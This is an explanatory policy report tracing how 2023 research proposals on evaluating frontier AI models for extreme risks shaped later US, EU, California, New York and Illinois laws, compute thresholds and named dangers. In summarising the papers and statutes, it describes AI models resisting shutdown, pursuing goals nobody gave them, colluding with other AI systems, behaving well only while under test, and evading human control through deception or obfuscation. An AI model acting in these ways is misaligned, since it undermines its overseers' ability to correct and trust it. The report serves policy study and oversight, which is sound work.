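# From the 2023 AI evaluation proposals to legal testing duties for frontier models

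## The 2023 proposals and the laws that came after them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a general-purpose model on a very broad body of text, code or images, and people can then use the same model to write software, translate or answer medical questions, although nobody built it for any one of these tasks. Since developers do not program such abilities one by one, they often learn what a new model can do only by testing it. A model evaluation is a test in which the evaluator gives the model tasks under set conditions and records how it performs.

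By 2023 researchers routinely evaluated models for accuracy, bias and toxic language. That year a group of them, many employed by the leading AI companies, proposed that developers also test whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, and consider the results when deciding whether to train it further or release it. Over the next three years, parts of this proposal entered legal texts of the European Union, the US federal government, California, New York and Illinois. Two papers from the spring and summer of 2023 contain most of the options lawmakers had.

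### What to test for, and what the results should decide

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues in May 2023, gave the idea its standard form. Its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, several universities and a handful of research organisations. They defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of political order, such as a war between states. They expected these risks to appear first at the frontier, which they defined loosely as models that come close to or exceed the average capabilities of the most capable existing models and also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. More capable models offer more ways to do harm, and researchers understand novel ones less well.

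The paper's central distinction is between two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that could cause extreme harm. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine such capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (telling whether it is in training, under test or in use) and self-proliferation (breaking out of its environment and keeping copies of itself running). An alignment evaluation measures whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully or against its developer's intent. Evaluators would check, for example, whether the model pursues goals nobody gave it, resists shutdown, colludes with other AI systems against human interests, or gives in to users who try to get at its dangerous abilities.

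As a rule of thumb, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* proposed that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. A bad capability result is therefore enough to classify a model as dangerous. To release it anyway, the developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence from alignment evaluations. That evidence is hard to get because a chatbot may say that it does not object to being shut down, but this reveals little about how it would act if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown. Evaluators would have to test a very wide range of situations, and the paper describes comprehensive alignment evaluations as likely to be the hardest part of the programme to build.

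Shevlane and colleagues wanted the results to inform four decisions.

- *Training.* Before a large training run the developer studies earlier and smaller models for warning signs, and during the run it repeats the evaluations at regular intervals. Sufficiently worrying results should lead it to delay or pause the run, after which it can look for the cause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model.
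- *Deployment*, the point at which others can use the model. The results feed a risk assessment of whether release is safe and which guardrails it needs. Exposure grows in steps as evidence accumulates, and testing goes on after release, because users discover abilities that the developer missed and because developers keep updating their models. The authors added that even internal use, such as a coding assistant for the company's own engineers, could require evaluation beforehand.
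- *Transparency.* Developers share noteworthy results with other developers, outside parties or regulators, and show their risk assessments to people who can criticise them before release.
- *Security.* A model that may have dangerous capabilities needs protection against thieves and insiders, and the surrounding systems need protection against the model. The proposed measures include isolation, monitoring and a way to disable the model quickly.

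The paper names three groups of testers. The first is the developer, which evaluates its own model. According to the paper, nothing can replace this, because the developer's staff have the deepest access and know the design. The second is outside researchers, who get access to the model, probably through an online interface, and either explore it freely or test particular properties. The third is independent auditors, who evaluate the model to judge, or help others judge, whether it is safe to train or deploy. A little outside testing of this kind had already taken place. The evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. But the paper described the supply of outside auditors as under-developed.

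"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) called evaluation necessary but not sufficient. An evaluation can overlook an ability that a model already has. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. A model that recognises a test could also behave well for the duration of the test. Developers that need a good result have a reason to train for it, which the paper compared to Volkswagen's emissions scandal. It also warned that too much trust in good results could itself lead to the release of risky models. The same limits apply to any law that requires an evaluation without setting standards for its quality.

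The paper closes with four suggestions to policymakers:

- track the development of dangerous capabilities systematically, perhaps with a formal reporting process;
- invest in outside safety evaluation;
- mandate external audits, both of highly capable general-purpose systems and of their developers' risk assessments;
- build extreme-risk evaluations into the regulation of deployment, and make clear that developers should not deploy models that pose extreme risks.

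### From evaluation to regulation

That left open how a regulator would know which models to examine, where the detailed requirements would come from, and what would happen to a company that ignored them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) addressed these questions in July. It clearly grew out of the May paper, since seven of its 24 authors had also co-written that one, and the group thanked Toby Shevlane for his comments.

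"Frontier AI Regulation" defines the frontier differently from the earlier proposal, as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition includes "could" because several of the proposed duties would apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. The paper acknowledges that this creates a difficulty, since a regulator would have to estimate a model's danger to decide whether the rules apply. Some of its authors preferred to define the frontier by the pursuit of new and broad capabilities. An appendix discusses a simpler substitute, a threshold of computing power used in training, which several of the later laws adopted in some form.

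Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why ordinary regulation by sector would fall short. Dangerous capabilities can emerge unpredictably and go unnoticed. Developers cannot reliably stop a deployed model from causing harm, because users keep finding ways around the safeguards. Models also spread. Meta released its LLaMa model to selected researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the files on several websites. Rules for hospitals or power stations do not cover a criminal who downloads the model. They concluded that regulation had to cover development, release and the period after release.

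"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) proposes a regime with three parts. The first is a process for writing and revising safety standards that involves AI developers, independent experts, academics and consumer representatives. The second is visibility for regulators through reporting requirements, audits and whistleblower protection. The third is compliance, with options ranging from voluntary certification, to an authority with the power to fine, to a government licence for deploying a frontier model and possibly for developing one. The paper argues that self-regulation alone would probably not suffice, but that licensing is warranted only for the highest-risk activities and was possibly excessive for the systems of 2023.

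To fill the regime with content they proposed four initial safety standards:

- Developers assess risk thoroughly, on the basis of evaluations of dangerous capabilities and of controllability, meaning how reliably a model does what its developer or user intends.
- Outside experts scrutinise the model, with enough skill, access, time and money to do it properly, and their findings go to the public or to a regulator.
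- Standardised protocols link the assessed risk to the manner of deployment.
- Developers keep watching for new information after release and repeat the assessment when it arrives; the authors suggested a lightweight version every three months or so.

The standard on deployment is the most specific. If the assessment finds no severe risk, the model needs no extra restrictions. If it finds none but leaves notable uncertainty, the developer monitors the model closely for a period, for example twelve months. If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer releases the model with guardrails such as identity checks on customers. If the risks are severe and the developer cannot reduce them with enough confidence, it does not deploy the model, protects it from theft and considers deleting it.

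The paper also listed drawbacks: slower innovation, power concentrated in the few companies that hold a licence, abuse by governments, and regulators who come to depend on the industry for expertise. Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write the paper, so it too relied on industry expertise, and it asked for detailed input from academia and civil society before anyone implemented its proposals.

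*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a survey cited by Anderljung and colleagues, found strong support for these views among the experts who replied. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, the survey team invited 92 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society to rate 50 statements about what the leading companies should do, and 51 replied. Of these, 98%, or all but one, agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment. Agreement was equally high for dangerous capability evaluations, third-party model audits and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm.

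The survey's sample was sympathetic to these practices. The survey team chose people for their expertise in AI safety and governance and their willingness to take part, and the team overlapped with the groups behind both papers. The answers therefore show agreement within a field and are weak evidence of what AI researchers at large think. Respondents from the AI companies agreed more strongly on average than those from academia or civil society, so the practices were not being imposed on the companies from outside. Support was weaker for involving the government. Notifying a state body before deployment was among the five statements with the lowest average agreement, though the average was still positive.

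### Eight ideas

Taken together, the two papers yield eight ideas against which one can compare the later legal texts.

1. Special duties fall on the developers of frontier models and leave the rest of the AI industry alone.
2. Developers test these models for named dangerous capabilities.
3. Developers also test for alignment, that is, for what a model tends to do as well as for what it is able to do.
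4. Testing runs through the whole life of a model: before and during training, before release, during internal use and after release.
5. People outside the company test the model too, and auditors check the developer's own assessment.
6. The results have consequences, up to a paused training run or a cancelled release.
7. Developers report results and incidents to regulators, and publish at least part of them.
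8. Standards become binding, and a public authority can enforce them, if necessary by withholding permission.

### The laws, and three kinds of duty

Seven texts matter most for what became of these ideas. Four are in force or soon will be, one is a voluntary code attached to a law, one never became law, and one was in effect for less than fifteen months.

| Text | Date | Status in December 2026 | What it does |
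|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US federal) | 30 October 2023 | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | Developers had to give the federal government information on their most capable models, including safety test results |
| EU AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024 | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, must evaluate them |
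| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | 10 July 2025 | In use; voluntary | Gives providers a way to show that they meet the Act's duties |
| SB 1047 (California) | Legislature passed it in August 2024 | Not law; Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Would have made developers assess models for critical harms before release |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework, and developers must report critical safety incidents |
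| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted December 2025; final version March 2026 | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports and registration with the state |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Enacted by October 2026 | Law; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar again, with independent audits of compliance |

The two dates given for New York's RAISE Act belong to different texts. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, gives 19 December 2025 as the date of enactment and summarises the 2025 version. The text on the New York State Senate website shows that a second bill, A9449, repealed that version and replaced it with a new article. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Accounts of the RAISE Act from 2025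 can therefore describe provisions that never took effect.

The text of the federal order contains evidence of a link to the 2023 papers. Anderljung and colleagues listed "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" among their examples of dangerous capabilities. Three months later the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined the models it covered partly by "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation." The similar wording suggests that the drafters worked from the paper or from a source common to both.

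New York's law mostly fits a route that Schuett and colleagues had sketched, in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards incorporate them, and legislators turn the standards into law. The New York legislature skipped formal standards. The legislative findings in A9449 describe frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, as an existing "industry best practice" among the major developers, and give uneven disclosure as the reason to make such documents mandatory.

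The texts in the table impose different kinds of duty, and much of the confusion about whether governments "require AI testing" comes from treating them as the same. A duty to test requires the developer to run evaluations, a duty to report requires it to give the government its test results, and a duty to publish requires it to describe its testing procedures publicly. A developer that runs no evaluations breaches a duty to test, but it may have nothing to report under a duty to report. It breaches a duty to publish only if it fails to produce the document or if the document promises evaluations that never took place.

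The EU AI Act imposes a duty to test. Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 required companies to report the results of red-team tests but did not itself order them to run any. The law firm Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) described the order as requiring both red-teaming and reporting. The trade publication CIO Dive later described it more accurately as a requirement to submit safety tests to the government. The order that replaced it, which Trump signed in June 2026, imposes neither duty. It relies on voluntary cooperation, as NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported, and expressly rules out reading its testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing, the strictest option Anderljung and colleagues discussed.

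California and New York built their laws around a duty to publish, but New York's law combines it with other kinds of duty. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so any promise to test in that document becomes enforceable. It must also report summaries of its risk assessments of internal use to the state, by default every three months. The law lets the developer choose its evaluations and the thresholds that count as dangerous.

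Whether mandated transparency is a sensible place to start is disputed. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, John Bailey argues that it is, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. Anderljung and colleagues also worried that premature rules would harden in place, but they concluded that governments should invest early in evaluation methods and standards and keep the requirements up to date, so that there is something definite to enforce. Some New York legislators want to go further than the state's current law. A proposed bill known as RAISE Act 2.0, described in PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* (November 2026), would add annual safety audits by outsiders.

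## Which developers and models the laws cover

Some duties under frontier laws begin before a model is trained, so a company needs to know by then whether the law applies to it. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models by dangers they could turn out to have, and conceded that binding rules would need a much more precise definition. An appendix to their paper discusses several approaches, none of which they found fully satisfying. A regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities, but nobody had a rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model would have them. A law could instead cover any model likely to outperform the best one already known to be safe. This is hard to judge, because a model that used less computing power than the safe one might still have a better algorithm or better data.

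Lawmakers took up the simplest of them, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP). The appendix gives 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, as an example and estimates that the computing for such a run would cost close to $100 million or more. A company plans its training compute beforehand, so it knows early whether its model will exceed the threshold. Compute also correlates with how capable a model becomes, and a developer that can pay for that much compute can probably pay for compliance. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a clear exemption for models below the threshold, mainly so that small companies and universities would have no doubt about their status.

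### The American line at 10^26 operations

Executive Order 14110, since revoked, combined a definition based on danger with a numerical threshold. Section 3(k) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly usable model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model met this definition even if it had safeguards against misuse. Section 4.2(b) left the technical conditions for the reporting duty to the Secretary of Commerce. Until the Secretary set them, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

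Anderljung and colleagues had used the main figure as an example three months earlier. The match is weak evidence of borrowing because the number is round, but the two texts also share a near-identical phrase about deception. The lower threshold, for biological models, departs from the paper, which left narrow models out of its definition, even dangerous ones, and suggested more targeted rules for them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used in AI, notes in *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* that both figures were interim. California, New York and the EU have no counterpart to the lower figure. Their rules for the most capable models apply only to models with general uses, so a model that only designs proteins falls outside them whatever its size.

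California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The bill's reach would have narrowed as computing became cheaper, because a training run of 10^26 operations would eventually have cost less than $100 million. In his veto message, Newsom criticised the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models.

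SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the cost threshold with one based on revenue. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as a person who has trained one or has started to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Other frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but do not need a frontier AI framework.

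According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made from them by knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The heavier duties fell on companies that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million on frontier models in total.

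The final version of New York's RAISE Act dropped the cost condition, the distillation clause and the spending test. It replaced them with California's definition of a frontier model, copied nearly verbatim according to Cooley, and California's $500 million revenue threshold. Two differences remain, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research. California's SB 53 contains neither limit.

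Revenue is easier to verify than the cost of a training run, and a revenue test spares young companies the heavier duties. But a start-up with billions from investors and little revenue has only the lighter duties, even if it trains the same model as a large rival. A start-up controlled by a large company counts as large, because the $500 million threshold includes affiliates' revenue.

### The European presumption

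The lower of the AI Act's two thresholds separates general-purpose models from the rest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at more than 10^23 training operations, for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. Both the figure and the list of outputs are indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much computation its developer used, because it cannot perform a wide range of tasks. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

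The duty to evaluate applies above the upper threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, dated 27 July 2026, still contains this threshold.

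Because a provider can foresee its compute, the procedure starts early:

1. The provider estimates the compute before the main training run begins. The estimate may be off by up to 30%.
2. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the provider notifies the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most, giving the figure and the method behind it. If the estimate is lower, the provider keeps counting for as long as it develops the model, since later training can push the total over the line.
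3. With the notification the provider may argue that the model is an exception. It has to produce the evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts showing that the model will not match the most advanced ones. Safeguards are no argument here, as they were none under the executive order.
4. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments. The duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts, they end, and the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

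The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The first three criteria in Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024) are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the amount of computation, which the Commission may also infer from training cost, time or energy use. The others are the types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and reach. The Act presumes a large reach once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

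The systemic-risk duties apply to a provider that places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, even if the provider is based outside the EU or releases the model under a free and open-source licence. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even a model the company never releases can count as placed on the market.

### Counting the operations, and models that change hands

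The guidelines offer two ways to calculate training compute. One multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. The other suits many large language models and needs only two quantities:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens takes about 5×10^25 operations.

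To check a model against the systemic-risk threshold, the provider adds up the computing used for everything that contributed to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data that is not public. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computing for all 100. It may leave out evaluations and red-teaming, so more testing cannot push a model over the threshold. It may also leave out failed experiments and, in distillation, the training of the larger model. The much shorter California and New York definitions count the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications, and leave the finer questions open.

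When the original provider develops its model further, the Commission regards the result as the same model. Under the guidelines, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider with duties of its own if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure and the original model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently so large.

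Anderljung and colleagues foresaw that under any such scheme, a developer could release a model just below the threshold and someone else could train it past the threshold. They suggested minimal requirements for openly released models at a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold, which none of these laws contains. The EU's rules still have this gap. Suppose a company openly releases a model trained with 8×10^24 operations and another company adds 2.5×10^24. The total of 1.05×10^25 is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the first company's model never crossed it. The second company does not become a provider under the indicative test, because it added less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could depart from its own test or designate the model, but neither company would have to notify it.

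SB 53 is less clear about companies that modify someone else's model. Its definition of a frontier model counts both the original training and later modifications, so a model can cross the threshold of 10^26 operations in stages. But it defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. On the more natural reading, the law does not cover a company that adds only a little training to someone else's model, though a court might count the original run towards the company's total. The law firm Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether New York's law, which has a similar definition, covers them.

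### Two invented models

Suppose one company trains a language model called Alder with 5×10^25 operations, and another trains one called Birch with 3×10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Both companies offer their models in the EU, California and New York. Each company's annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, is $200 million at first and later rises to $600 million.

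| Law | Alder, at either revenue | Birch, $200 million revenue | Birch, $600 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Not covered | Reporting duty | Reporting duty |
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Frontier developer, lighter duties | Large frontier developer, all duties |
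| RAISE Act, December 2025 version (replaced) | Not covered | Large developer, all duties | Large developer, all duties |
| RAISE Act, final version (from January 2027) | Not covered | Frontier developer, lighter duties | Large frontier developer, all duties |

Alder's maker must notify the Commission and evaluate its model, but it would have no duties under any of the American texts even if its revenue grew a thousandfold. Revenue matters only for Birch, and only in California and under New York's final text. The New York amendment moved Birch's maker from the heavier set of duties to the lighter one for as long as it is small, although the model and its training cost had not changed.

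### The dispute over compute as a trigger

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the main weakness of a compute threshold. Algorithms improve, so the same number of operations yields a more capable model every year, and a model below a fixed threshold becomes more likely to be dangerous. They suggested lowering the threshold by a formula tied to the benchmark results of new models, much as US law adjusts sums of money for inflation, but none of these laws includes such a formula.

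In the EU, by contrast, the pressure has been to raise the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Nearly everyone can call 10^25 outdated because the figure serves two purposes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to catch every model able to do grave harm, while growing training budgets are a reason to raise it if the aim is to single out the few models at the frontier. The Act's wording favours raising it, since it measures a model against "the most advanced" ones, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time, although a model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safer when others overtake it.

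Distillation is a second way to stay below the computation thresholds, because a smaller model can acquire much of a larger one's ability with a fraction of the computation. If a rival used 8×10^24 operations to distill Birch into its own model, neither California's law nor New York's final text would cover that model as a frontier model. In the EU, the systemic-risk duties would apply only if the model were designated.

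Computation at the time of use raises the same difficulty. A model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can solve problems that it fails when it answers at once. This computation happens after training, so it does not count towards any of the thresholds. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ a great deal in what they can do for a user who is willing to pay for longer answers.

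The best reply is that a trigger based on capability has the same problem as the 2023 definition, because someone must assess a model to learn whether the rules apply. A compute threshold can settle that before training starts, and the European Commission considers compute the most suitable criterion available, though an imperfect proxy. This is a good defence of compute as a first filter, provided that a regulator can also cover models that the threshold misses. In the EU, the power to designate models does that, at least on paper, and the criteria include tools and autonomy, which directly affect what a model can do in use.

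California and New York have no such backstop. Their definitions include the 10^26 threshold, so they don't cover an unusually capable model just below it. The findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53 state that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and leave that risk to future legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will cover it and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The recommendations go to the legislature, and only the legislature can change the threshold.

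### How many models cross the lines

Many developers do not publish their models' training compute, so outsiders usually have to estimate it, and counts of models above 10^25 differ. *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a compliance briefing by Tech Jacks Solutions, gives more than 30, a figure it attributes at second hand to Epoch AI. Tech Jacks Solutions had given 12 for April 2026, also citing Epoch AI. The lower figure covers only "notable" models, which may explain part of the gap, but neither figure is firm. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months.

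Counts for the 10^26 threshold depend even more on estimates, because the few companies involved have strong reasons for secrecy. Official lists should eventually help. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it classifies as carrying systemic risk. New York's regulator must publish the names of large frontier developers that file the state's required disclosure statement, but its list will not name models or include frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

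The Commission could change the European compute threshold by a delegated act, a legal instrument that amends details of a law without reopening it. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported, from an internal note seen by the news service MLex, that the year's priorities included a review of the threshold but not work on the systemic-risk criteria. Two months later, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

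## Which dangers the laws name

The 2023 papers listed dangerous capabilities to look for in a model. Shevlane and colleagues named nine. Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples: helping a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, spreading persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control reappear in nearly every later text. Only the EU's texts name manipulation as a separate danger, and some of the nine capabilities barely appear in the laws.

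### The federal order

Executive Order 14110 comes closest to the wording of either paper. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", in section 3(k) of the official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gives three examples of what such a model might do:

- substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
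- enable powerful cyberattacks on a wide range of targets by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically;
- permit the evasion of human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

Anderljung and colleagues had written "deception and obfuscation". The order changed "and" to "or", so the legal description also covers a model that hides what it is doing without deceiving anyone outright. The order also added "oversight", which includes a model that escapes monitoring but otherwise does as it is told.

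Besides this near-identical phrase, two details link the order to the paper. The order's examples follow the sequence of the paper's list but leave out disinformation. A footnote in the paper also warns of harm "via automation of vulnerability discovery and exploitation", while the order has "through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". A common source could explain part of the overlap, because the opening of the order's definition, about broad training data and self-supervision (learning by predicting parts of the data itself), resembles a definition of foundation models that Anderljung and colleagues quote from earlier work. The order contains no citation that would settle the matter, but three matches in one short definition make it likely that the definition drew on the paper.

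The order's first section lists disinformation among the harms of irresponsible AI use, alongside fraud and discrimination, but section 3(k) leaves it out, so the drafters did not simply overlook it. Section 3(k) introduces its three examples with "such as by", so a model with another seriously dangerous ability could also have met the definition.

The order that Trump signed in June 2026, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), is much narrower. It designates a model as a "covered frontier model" only for advanced cyber capabilities, not for risks of biological weapons or loss of control. Government agencies develop a classified benchmarking process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which results are high enough for designation. The 2023 authors found this kind of capability-based trigger hard to write into binding rules, but it is easier here because developers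 take part voluntarily.

### The European list

The EU's list is the longest. It starts in Recital 110 of the AI Act, a paragraph in the preamble that guides interpretation but imposes no duty of its own. The recital lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also lists dangers identified by "international approaches", including CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, problems of control relating to alignment with human intent, models that copy themselves or train other models, and disinformation. Several of these match the nine capabilities of Shevlane and colleagues, but the recital does not identify the approaches it means, so the similarity does not establish that it drew on their paper.

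There is better evidence that the Code of Practice descends from the 2023 papers, since two people who led its drafting had worked on them. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the working groups, co-wrote the May paper, and Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, co-wrote both. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure with a fixed list of dangers and an open one.

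The fixed list contains four risks that signatories must always assess. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. These are close to Anderljung and colleagues' four examples, with manipulation in place of disinformation.

For the open list, signatories compile other risks that could stem from the model and decide which are systemic. They start from the types of risk in an appendix, which ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation working on responsible AI, summarises as risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. They must also consider past incidents, what they know about similar models, and information from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. A danger that nobody thought of in 2025 can therefore enter the assessment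 without an amendment.

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts of the Code also included infringement of fundamental rights on the fixed list. The final version puts fundamental rights among the wider types of risk, so a signatory has to consider them but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

### California and New York: from abilities to harms

California's first bill, SB 1047, was initially close to the 2023 papers. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, an early version focused on whether a model had a "hazardous capability", meaning that people could use the model to cause certain grave harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without it. A developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably exclude such a capability, allowing for a margin of safety and for changes after training.

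The version that the legislature passed used "critical harm" instead, which it defined by a list of outcomes. As AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces it, the term covered harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, conduct by a model under limited human oversight that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other grave harms of comparable severity. Developers would still have had to assess whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

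SB 53 went through a similar change. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the final votes, records that amendments folded the definition of "dangerous capabilities", the central term of the 2023 papers, into the definition of "catastrophic risk". A risk now qualifies only if the harm is large enough and the model causes it in one of three ways:

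1. by giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
2. by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
3. by evading the control of its developer or user.

This list treats human misuse unevenly. The weapons clause applies if a terrorist uses a model to make a nerve agent, but if a criminal gang uses the same model to attack a power grid and directs it at each step, the harm falls outside the definition because the model acted under human supervision. SB 1047 would have covered the gang's attack if the model had conducted it or supplied precise instructions. The approach in the 2023 papers and the federal order would also have covered it, because that approach was based on what a model makes possible, whoever gives the commands.

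SB 53's weapons clause also differs from the order's in testing whether a model's help reaches expert level, rather than whether the model lowers the barrier for non-experts. Both California texts exclude harm from information that people could find elsewhere, though SB 53 does so only where the information is available in substantially similar form.

New York's original RAISE Act defined critical harm as harm caused through weapons or autonomous crimes. The amended final version repeats California's three routes to harm almost word for word (New York State Senate, 2026).

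| Danger | Executive Order 14110, section 3(k) | EU Code, fixed list | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act, original (replaced) | SB 53 and final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes, on critical infrastructure | Only as a crime without meaningful human intervention | Only without meaningful human oversight |
| Evading control | Yes | Yes | Only as a crime under limited oversight | In the testing procedure, not the definition of harm | Yes |
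| Manipulation | No | Yes | No | No | No |

California's SB 53 can still cover manipulation indirectly. Its listed crimes include "theft by false pretense", which would apply to a model that acts alone and talks people out of their savings. Misleading voters is not one of the listed crimes, however persuasive the model is.

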